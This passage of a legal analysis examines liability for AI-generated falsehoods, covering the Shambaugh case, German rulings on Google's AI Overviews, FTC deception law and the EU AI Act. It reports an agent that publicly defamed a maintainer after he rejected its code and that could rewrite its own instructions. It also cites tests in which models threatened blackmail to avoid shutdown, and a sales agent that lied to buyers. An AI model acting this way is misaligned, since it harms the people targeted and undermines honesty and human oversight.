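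Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated search summary that falsely told users the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers because of the summary. If the court treats the company as a private figure, it would have to prove only negligence, and its claim would then avoid two of the problems that defeated Walters's.

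The rival candidate in the bribery video has the same problem as Walters, because someone running for mayor must prove actual malice. The campaign may have been negligent in letting an agent post without approval, but actual malice requires more than negligence, and its staff could not have had serious doubts about a clip they had never seen. The rival has a much better case if the staff find the clip and leave it online. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who knows that defamatory material is on display on their property, and unreasonably fails to remove it, is liable for its continued publication. The classic case concerned graffiti on the wall of a tavern's toilet, but a court could apply the same rule to a campaign's social media account, and libel would then cover conduct that Texas's deepfake offence does not.

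### "You respond, dont ask me"

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes his encounter with an AI agent that had a blog. Shambaugh is a private individual who volunteers to help maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 the agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands each contribution.

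The agent then looked into his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised in another post but left the attack online.

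The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines. After several days its owner anonymously came forward and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had told it to find and fix bugs, blog frequently and manage its own reminders. When it reported comments on its work, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional". The owner kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

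The owner also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as "a scientific programming God", advised it to "call things out" and not to "stand down", and encouraged it to champion free speech. It prohibited being obnoxious or leaking private information and called everything else "fair game". The agent could edit the file, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

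Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without its owner's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Activity logs support the first explanation, since the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But logs of this kind show only that software was running, so they can't rule out a message from the owner.

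The incident led to a second unintended deception. A reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site, used AI while covering the story, and the published article contained quotations that Shambaugh never gave. This time he had an obvious publisher to complain to. The site retracted the article, admitted the error and identified its cause, and the reporter apologised.

### A claim against the agent's owner

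Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and has not described any plan to sue. If he sued, an American court would probably treat the case as libel and apply a negligence standard, because courts don't usually let a plaintiff avoid the limits on libel by relabeling a claim about damaging speech.

His first difficulty would be that calling someone insecure or prejudiced is usually opinion, which the First Amendment protects unless it implies a false fact. He would have to identify specific invented details and show that they harmed his reputation. Harm might be hard to show, since his own account of the affair spread widely and he believes it worked. He would also have to argue that he was a private figure when the post appeared. That seems right for a volunteer who reviews code, though a defendant might reply that he had a public role in a debate over AI contributions.

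He has a better case on duty and breach. Someone who gives software a public blog, tells it to write about its dealings with other people and lets it publish unread can reasonably be expected to take some care over what it publishes about them. The owner could easily have required approval for any post that named a person, read the blog every day, or stopped the agent when the complaints began. Approving posts would have defeated some of the purpose of the experiment, because the owner had set up the blog partly to avoid receiving messages from the agent. But that inconvenience to a hobbyist matters less than the risk to strangers.

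A negligence claim can also succeed against an owner who never reads what the agent produces. Prosecutors in Minnesota and buyers suing for reckless deceit must show that the owner was aware of a risk about a particular video or statement, and an owner who read nothing was not aware of one. In negligence, failing to read it is the careless act, so the less the owner supervised the agent, the weaker the owner's defense.

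Proof is the largest obstacle. Shambaugh thinks it is practically impossible to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent is running on, and he knows the owner only through an anonymous statement. A court could order platforms to reveal account details, but the owner might have given false ones. The statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but in context a "not" seems to be missing. A plaintiff's lawyer would want the owner's original messages to the agent. If the owner had ordered the attack, the case would become one of ordinary deliberate libel. Otherwise, the messages would still show how little the owner supervised the agent.

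### A claim against the developers

It is harder to find a developer to sue. The owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw's programmers supplied the software that connected those models to the internet. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents traceable and their operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

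If the logs showed which model wrote the post, its developer would cite *Walters* and argue that it knew only that models sometimes misbehave. It would also argue that the owner chose the personality, the tools and the lack of supervision. Shambaugh's evidence weakens this second argument. He was struck by how ordinary the personality file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards. If mildly boastful instructions can produce a personal attack, the fault may lie partly in the model.

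The owner can use the same fact to argue that nobody would expect such tame instructions to lead to harm. The owner and the developer would then blame each other, and both might blame the agent, though California now restricts that argument. A jury doesn't have to choose between them, because two careless parties can both be liable for one injury.

Shambaugh would still need to show what the developer should have done. A developer could train a model to refuse to publish research about a named individual without a human's approval, but that would also hamper an agent that drafts news reports or writes references. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also point out that they cannot monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

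### How much does anyone have to foresee?

Both defendants would argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Shambaugh himself calls the case the first of its kind. An owner who asks an agent to fix bugs might expect bad code or a rude comment, but would hardly expect it to investigate a stranger and then publicly denounce them. Developers can argue more generally that even the people who train a model cannot list everything it will do.

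Judges have long had to deal with harm that happens in a surprising way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, the vapour exploded and he was badly burned. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction threw the liquid over a man standing nearby. The injured man lost because the Court of Appeal thought an eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash.

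The judges described the risk more broadly in the first case than in the second, and it is hard to reconcile the two any other way. How broadly a court describes the risk would also decide much of the argument about AI. Nobody foresaw that an agent would research a programmer and accuse him of prejudice because he rejected its code. A court could instead describe the risk as AI sometimes producing falsehoods, which everybody foresaw, but a description that broad brings back the strict liability that Cason rejected.

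A fair description would include the fact that the owner set up an agent with a public blog, orders to respond to people without asking first, and a personality that did not back down. It seems foreseeable that such an agent might publish something false and damaging about a person who disagreed with it, even if nobody could have guessed who or why. Shambaugh similarly calls the attack a "predictable (even if unintended)" result in the scenario where the owner wrote the file. If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the owner was careless earlier, in letting it rewrite its own instructions and not checking the changes.

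The reply is weaker when the agent had no obvious means of doing the harm. An owner might give an agent only a calculator and a folder of data, with no internet access, and the agent might then find an unknown flaw in the software, get online and post a libel. The owner could reasonably say that publication was not among the risks of that setup. The developer might bear more responsibility if it had seen the model escape similar restrictions in its own tests.

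Test results can weaken a developer's defence. Shambaugh points to experiments at Anthropic in which models threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A defendant could cite that caveat to argue that the harm was not foreseeable, but attacking someone's reputation to remove an obstacle is recognisably the same kind of behaviour as those threats. Now that there is a public example, the next owner of an agent that does this will find it harder to claim they could not have expected it.

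A plaintiff who shows that the harm was foreseeable must also identify a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. Almost everyone can foresee that some drivers will have accidents, but that does not make driving negligent. This requirement to identify a precaution is the sound part of *Walters*. The hit piece differs because the agent's owner could have prevented it by reading a blog post.

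### Google's own words in Munich

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about two local publishing companies. The court did not have to find that anyone was negligent. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its search results.

Google's autocomplete suggested pairing one publisher's name with the German word for "scam". A search for that combination produced an answer that began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it to firms it had no connection with. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that the first source cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still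 produced a similar answer.

German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect interferer, responsible for unlawful material on other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court instead treated Google as a direct interferer, because an overview composes an answer rather than just listing links. The judges relied mainly on the absence of the false connections from all of the linked pages. If the overview were not Google's own statement, the publishers would have had nobody to sue for it.

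The ruling did not formally depend on fault, because the judgment states that a person can be an interferer under section 1004 of the German Civil Code regardless of fault. But the publishers asked only for an order to stop, and a claim for damages would normally require intent or negligence. The court also left open whether a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, because it was undisputed that Google had received one. A future defendant could therefore argue that it must have notice before a court can act, which would make liability depend on something close to knowledge.

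The court treated readers in nearly the opposite way from the court in *Walters*. Google argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared users with readers who see only the front page of a newspaper, and held that a self-contained false statement is actionable even if further research would disprove it. The overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might have helped Google, though the judges also remarked that a summary would lose much of its value if users had to check it link by link.

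It also did not help Google that no person had meant what the overview said. German courts interpret a statement as an impartial and reasonable audience would understand it, whatever the speaker intended. When the Munich judges weighed the publishers' reputation against free expression, they gave less weight to an opinion generated by an algorithm because it was not any person's belief. The absence of a human mind behind the words, which is the defence in a fraud trial, therefore counted against Google.

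Google said that an update had since removed the text. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop, and the system might produce the claims again. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. Two of the publishers' requests failed, one because they had not disproved the claim and the other because the overviews had never contained the alleged claim.

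Under this approach, the rival in the bribery video could probably get an order against the campaign without proving what its staff knew or should have known. The order would protect the rival from future posts but would not compensate for votes already lost.

The ruling is only preliminary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. No appeal decision appears to have followed, so the injunction seems to stand for now. The evidence is mixed on whether German courts are converging on the Munich view, as Vetrugno thinks they are. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for an overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation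 scents. That court regarded AI Overviews as merely a new format for search results, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the disagreement, since an appeal court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in another case about a company's responsibility for AI output.

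## US consumer law and the EU AI Act: definitions that turn on effect

The Munich judges read Google's overview as a reasonable member of the public would, regardless of what anyone had meant by it. Two statutes with a much wider reach take the same approach. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, can stop a seller's misleading claim without proving intent to mislead. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deepfake by how it would appear to the people who see it, and bans some AI deception because of its effect. Where these laws apply, a company cannot rely on its staff's honesty as a complete defence.

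### What the FTC has to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws unfair or deceptive business practices but does not define deception. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from its past cases:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the agency considers a reasonable member of that group.
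- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

None of the elements concerns the seller's state of mind. The agency also doesn't have to find a customer who believed the claim, because a likelihood of deception is enough.

The second element protects sellers when only a few people misread a claim unreasonably. In an example the letter quotes from a 1963 decision, an American baker may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people might think it all comes from Denmark. But a claim that misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive, and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about cost, safety, durability or quality.

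Evidence of the seller's state of mind can still help the agency. If the seller intended a particular reading, the agency presumes that the reading is reasonable. If the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, the agency presumes that it was material. The agency can also prove both points without these presumptions. State of mind matters more for opinions, which are actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold them. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent that writes "I think this is the best laptop for you". The agency would probably avoid the problem by arguing that the sentence is deceptive because it implies a factual basis that the seller does not have.

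### Money usually requires more

The definition does not require intent, but the FTC Act and the case law tie several remedies to what the seller knew or should have known. A careless seller and a swindler can therefore face different consequences.

| What the FTC wants | What it must show about state of mind |
|---|---|
| An order to stop a deceptive practice | Nothing |
| Refunds for customers, after such an order | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
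| Refunds for breach of a specific FTC rule | Nothing |
| A civil penalty for breach of a specific FTC rule | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, that the rule prohibits the practice |
| A civil penalty for a practice that the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against someone else | Actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful |
| A civil penalty for breach of an order against the same seller | Nothing |

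The FTC used to get refunds more simply, by asking a federal court for an injunction and repayment together. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), so the refund provisions in the table now matter more.

The last row covers sellers already under an order. Each breach can cost them more than $50,000, even if nobody at the company knew about it, although courts consider good faith when they set the amount.

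### The laptop shop before the FTC

The FTC would need only the chat logs and the stock records to show that the laptop shop deceived its buyers, while a fraud prosecutor would struggle to find anyone at the shop who meant to cheat them. The AI agent's statement that the used batteries were new is an express claim about quality, so the FTC would presume that it was material, and a reasonable buyer has no reason to doubt a claim on a shop's own website.

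It would also make no difference whether the agent lied or misread the records, because its answer is equally likely to mislead buyers.

The shop might point to a notice under the chat window warning that AI can make mistakes. The FTC regards fine print and pro forma disclaimers as often too weak to correct a misleading claim. It also says a sale that begins with a deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Offering refunds would not be a defence either. The agency's letter cites a case against Sears in which it decided that a money-back guarantee does not make up for the time and trouble of returning a large purchase. Blaming the software probably wouldn't help much, since buyers were dealing with the shop, and Utah has expressly ruled out that defence under its consumer law.

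An agent can break section 5 without saying anything demonstrably false. Most objective advertising claims imply that the seller has grounds for them, and the FTC treats an advertisement without a reasonable basis as deceptive. If the agent promised ten hours of battery life and nobody had tested the batteries, the claim would be deceptive even if some of them lasted that long.

The FTC could fairly easily obtain an order to stop, but refunds are less certain. Selling old batteries as new is plainly dishonest, so a court might find that the practice itself meets the refund test. The shop would answer that the test refers to what a reasonable person would have known "under the circumstances", and that a reasonable manager would not have known what the agent was telling people. The court would then have to consider negligence, which is not part of the definition of deception. Buyers cannot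 sue under the FTC Act, but many state consumer laws resemble it and allow private claims.

### Rytr and the suppliers of tools

The developer of the shop's model is harder to hold liable, since it made no claim to the buyers. The FTC was divided over when such a supplier is liable in its case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant.

The FTC brought its case against Rytr in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply. One of Rytr's functions wrote reviews and testimonials, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint alleged that the function's "likely only use" was to help people write fake reviews. The agency argued that Rytr gave others the means to deceive, and that the service was unfair because it could generate reviews in bulk without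 regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

A year later Ferguson was chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the agency cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new leadership listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

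- It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use what it supplies to violate section 5.

The order concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. The company had written no marketing material, and its tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. The complaint showed that some subscribers had generated huge numbers of reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known those subscribers were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews. Ferguson had objected in his dissent that the original theory would equally condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones" and anything else a false advertiser might use.

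The unfairness claim failed for related reasons. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency found that the complaint established neither a likely injury nor an absence of benefits.

The reversal followed a change of political control, so a later commission could change course again. The reversal's comparison with pencils is also weaker than it looks, because a pencil does not supply the content. According to the agency, Rytr's tool wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort from the user. A user who asked for a review and posted it unread might publish details that no human had thought of. But the objection that the complaint identified no published fake is strong, and the 2024 commission had no good answer to it in its pleading.

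Only the third situation is a serious risk for the laptop shop's developer. The developer knows that its model sometimes deceives customers when given a sales target. It can argue that this is not the same as knowing that a particular shop will break the law, and the agency's refusal to infer knowledge from Rytr's usage records supports that argument. A report from the shop, or a stream of complaints naming it, would weaken the argument. American law takes account of what the developer knew or had reason to know, but a shop can violate section 5 innocently. The developer could therefore have reason to know of a violation that the shop itself has not noticed.

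### Manipulation and deception under Article 5

European legislators cover suppliers more directly. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, so it binds both providers, the Act's term for developers that offer a system under their own name, and deployers. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the rest of the prohibition into three conditions:

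- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

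The Commission reads the ban as covering systems that manipulate or deceive people "without any human intending them to do so". The word "purposefully" seems to conflict with "or the effect", and a provider could argue that it exempts a system that taught itself to mislead, because nobody chose the technique. The Commission rejects this argument. It treats deceptive techniques as a separate category that "purposefully" does not qualify, and explains that even purposefully manipulative techniques need not reflect any human's purpose. A system may pick up manipulation from training data that contains a lot of it, or learn that manipulation earns better ratings from the people who score its answers. It may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance at the task. El and Zou's models, which invented more figures after training on simulated votes, came close to this description.

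The Commission supports its reading with the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. On this reading, the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system, so a provider's or deployer's intent is sufficient but not necessary.

This reading is a sensible way to make the ban work, but it is not the only possible one. "Purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes what it does to people, so both words could still have meaning if the ban required a human to have chosen the technique. Someone facing a fine would certainly argue this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges.

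The Commission accepts that a generative system that incidentally presents false information, or hallucinates, may not be deploying a deceptive technique. This applies in particular if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. An error is therefore harder to excuse when the provider took less care or the setting is more sensitive. This is close to a negligence standard, though the Commission presents it as part of the meaning of "deceptive".

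### How much harm is significant?

The harm condition excludes most everyday deception. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. It recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant, so a bruise, for example, is not enough. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

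One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that a provider built to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and some can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer something like a heart attack. Although the provider intended none of this, the ban applies if it took no appropriate measures to prevent it. The ban does not cover harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee.

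If the laptop shop were in Lyon, its agent would probably be deploying a deceptive technique under the EU AI Act, because it had the right information and found that a false answer sold more laptops. Buyers made a decision they would not have made otherwise. But each buyer lost the difference in value between a new battery and an old one, which is unlikely to count as significant harm, however many buyers there were.

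The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which resembles section 5, would fit better. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and he got a bill for a few extra days. The Court of Justice held that a false statement to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, whether or not the company made it intentionally. A consumer authority could take action against the shop in Lyon on the same basis after one false answer about a battery.

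### A deepfake is what looks like one

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, video or audio recording that AI has created or altered, that resembles "existing" people, places, objects, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This definition depends on how the content appears, whereas the Texas definition requires the maker to intend to deceive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the assessment is objective and does not require the deployer to have intended to deceive or mislead anyone.

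Content can be a deepfake because it is inauthentic or because it is untruthful. It is inauthentic if it is not what it purports to be, for example because the person in it never spoke, and untruthful if it misrepresents the facts. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff on last year's results is a deepfake even if the results are accurate and the executive approved the script. An AI-generated product photograph is also a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is.

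The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to cover content that resembles something that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which analyses an earlier draft with the same reading, points out that a realistic picture of an invented person would therefore be a deepfake. This reading strains the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a court might not accept it. Depictions of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or of mice debating cheese in an advertisement are not deepfakes, because nobody would take them for real.

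The relevant audience is the one the deployer can reasonably foresee, not an average viewer. If children or elderly people are likely to see a clip and would be fooled by it, the clip may meet the definition even if most adults would recognise it as fake. A deployer does not have to allow for people who see the content only because someone else spread it beyond its intended channels. AI effects in a film are usually not deepfakes, since viewers do not expect every explosion to be real, but a digital replica of a dead actor probably is one.

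### Who has to label what

Article 50 attaches duties to AI content and to systems that talk to people. (It also covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, which raise other issues.)

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or agent that interacts with people | Design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it | Standard editing help, or changes that do not substantially alter the input |
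| Deployer of a system that generates a deepfake | Disclose, visibly or audibly, that the content is artificial | A lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works |
| Deployer of a system that generates text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is artificial | Human review or editorial control, plus a person or company with editorial responsibility |

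Each duty also has an exception for uses the law authorises for fighting crime. A person who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer and does not have to label the content. Social media platforms and broadcasters that only pass on what others have made are not deployers either.

A deployer must have authority over the system. The European Commission defines authority as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control over its operation. An organisation that lets an agent make and publish videos by itself is therefore still the deployer of everything the agent makes. This avoids the dispute a prosecutor would face in Texas or Minnesota over whether a person "created" or "disseminated" something the agent posted without being asked.

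The exception for text gives companies a reason to have a person review what an agent writes, because under Article 50 that review can remove the duty to label it. In fraud or libel law, by contrast, a manager who reads the text may acquire the knowledge that makes the company liable. The review must include at least a check of the facts by someone who knows the subject. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the human has approved the text. The exception does not cover video, so a campaign must label a deepfake even if a person has carefully reviewed and approved it.

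### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It kept the original date for deployers' labelling duties but gave some providers more time for machine-readable marking. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, while newer ones had to comply from the start. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes generated before 2 August, but they must label an older text if they publish it after that date without human review.

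The Omnibus also added a ban to Article 5. Since 2 December, the article has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). Here too, state of mind can affect the penalty, since authorities may consider whether a breach was negligent or intentional when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be.

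Companies can demonstrate compliance with the rules on marking and labelling by signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Signing is voluntary, and independent experts wrote the code with the EU's AI Office facilitating, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). In July the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have kept to the code, and may reduce a fine in light of their efforts. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways, and the Commission warns them to expect more requests for information.

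### The bribery video in two jurisdictions

In the United States, the FTC could not act against the campaign's video of the rival taking a bribe. Section 5 covers acts in or affecting commerce, and the FTC (2016) has limited at least one of its policy statements on deceptive content to commercial speech that it has authority to regulate. It decides what is commercial using factors from a 1988 case about newspaper space that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds bought to discuss a study of smoking and heart disease. The factors include whether the speaker paid for the space, mentioned a product and had an economic motive. A mayoral campaign may have paid to promote its video, but it is seeking votes rather than selling a product.

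The exclusion depends on the purpose of the message, not on who appears in it. If the laptop shop's agent made a video of the same candidate recommending its laptops, section 5 would clearly apply. The difference between commercial and political speech also explains why Congress could leave intent out of consumer law when California could not safely leave it out of an election law. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech but does protect many falsehoods about politics.

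If the election were in Lyon, the AI Act would cover the video. The Act is not limited to commercial conduct, and the Commission's examples of deepfakes include a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech. The campaign, as the deployer, would be in breach as soon as the first voter saw the video, whatever the staff knew, because its agent posted a realistic video of a real person without a label. The duty applies again to each new person who sees the video, so leaving it online prolongs the breach. The rival could complain to the national authority without proving anything about the campaign's state of mind. The company behind the video generator would have met its own duty if it had marked the file in machine-readable form.

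If the agent had added the words "generated with AI", however, the campaign would have complied with Article 50 even though the video falsely accused the rival of taking a bribe. The label would show that the video was made with AI but not whether the accusation was true, and some voters would assume that the video reconstructed a real event. The European Commission notes that labelling does not make unlawful content lawful, so the rival would still have a claim under national defamation law.

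Article 5 bans the deception itself. A video that an agent invented to win votes is more than an incidental error, and elections are one of the sensitive contexts in which even errors are hard to excuse. The obstacle is again harm. Voters who change their minds because of a false story have been wronged, but they have not obviously suffered physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. The European Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can accompany those four kinds. The rival might prove serious distress or the loss of a salary, but since authorities are instructed to read the ban narrowly, they would probably prefer the simpler case under Article 50.

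### Satire, honest mistakes and imaginary audiences

Critics of effects-based definitions can point first to satire. A satirist's fake may fool people even if the satirist meant to make them laugh, as the judge in the Hawaii case pointed out. American consumer law largely avoids this problem because it covers only commercial claims, and the FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The AI Act covers satire but relaxes the disclosure requirement, so satirists can disclose their use of AI in a way that doesn't hamper enjoyment of the work, perhaps in the credits, depending on the context.

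The lighter rule only partly protects satire, because it applies only if the work is evidently satirical to the people who see it. Content that mixes satire with information needs the standard label. Deadpan satire gets the least protection because it works by being briefly believable. Labelling weakens the joke, but a European satirist can still publish. An American court that applied strict scrutiny would probably find even a labelling requirement like this too restrictive, as the Californian judge did.

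The objection about honest error is stronger. A business that tests its agent carefully, corrects faults promptly and still misleads one customer has broken the law under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and possibly under section 5. Calling such a business deceptive may seem unfair, and a newspaper or a campaign under the same rule might avoid saying anything it could not prove. The usual reply is that the customer has lost just as much as they would from a deliberate deception, and that an order to stop or a duty to label is not a punishment. This reply is convincing as long as the severe consequences depend on fault, as the FTC's penalties mostly do. European authorities also consider fault when setting fines. The reply is less convincing for a company already under an FTC order, which can owe a penalty for an error it tried hard to prevent.

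Judging how an audience would understand content also involves guesswork. The FTC often decides what an advertisement implies by reading it, without surveying consumers. The number of people who make up a significant minority is unclear. The courts in Georgia and Munich reached nearly opposite conclusions about how far readers trust AI output. Audience understanding is even harder to judge when an agent adjusts what it tells each customer, since there may be no common message for a reasonable person to assess.

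Intent, like effect, must be inferred, and most of the evidence for it is in the defendant's possession or mind. Both sides can gather evidence about audiences by commissioning surveys, calling customers as witnesses or showing the content to a sample of people. The effects test has an even greater advantage with an AI agent, because the logs record exactly what each customer read, whereas a search for someone's intent may find nothing.

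A definition based on effect can weaken as audiences change. Under the AI Act, content is a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful, and the Commission accepts that it may not appear so to an audience that expects neither authenticity nor truth. If people come to assume that any political video might be fake, a campaign could argue that its video no longer misleads anyone. If that argument succeeded, the Act would protect people less as fakes became more common. Regulators can answer that some viewers will always be more trusting, and that the foreseeable audience includes them. Reliable labelling may also help people continue to expect unlabelled video to be authentic, but only if most deployers comply, including those whose agents publish without supervision.

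## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools: strict liability for the provider

Minnesota's 2026 law on nudification, the use of software to make fake intimate pictures of real people, goes further than most consumer law because it leaves fault out of its penalties too. It defines the forbidden images by how they would appear to a viewer. The company behind the software can face a penalty of up to $500,000 each time somebody makes one, regardless of what the company knew. A federal appeals court has suspended the law while it considers a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

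### What HF 1606 prohibits

Only one legislator in either house voted against the bill, HF 1606. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, software nudifies an image or video if two things are true of the result:

- It shows an intimate part that was not visible in the original picture of an identifiable person.
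- It is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the part belongs to that person.

The act takes its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh as well as the groin, buttocks and breasts. The ban can therefore cover a picture that contains no nudity. The state accepts that it covers a fake that puts a fully dressed person in a Speedo.

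Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let a user nudify an image with it, or nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and an injunction. The state attorney general can seek a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful access, download or use.

The act does not contain the word "knowingly" or any equivalent. The closest term is "allow", since arguably nobody allows what they don't know about or cannot prevent. A court that wanted to uphold the law might read the word that way. But the ban on nudifying for a user has no such word, and that ban would usually also cover a company whose model generates the picture.

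The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning that a human creator must apply substantial individual skill and judgment to the output. This exempts conventional photo-editing software. A chatbot provider could also argue that it is exempt if its safeguards were so good that only an expert could get an intimate picture out of the chatbot. That argument would fail once somebody posted a way around the safeguards online for others to copy.

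### Users who want the picture

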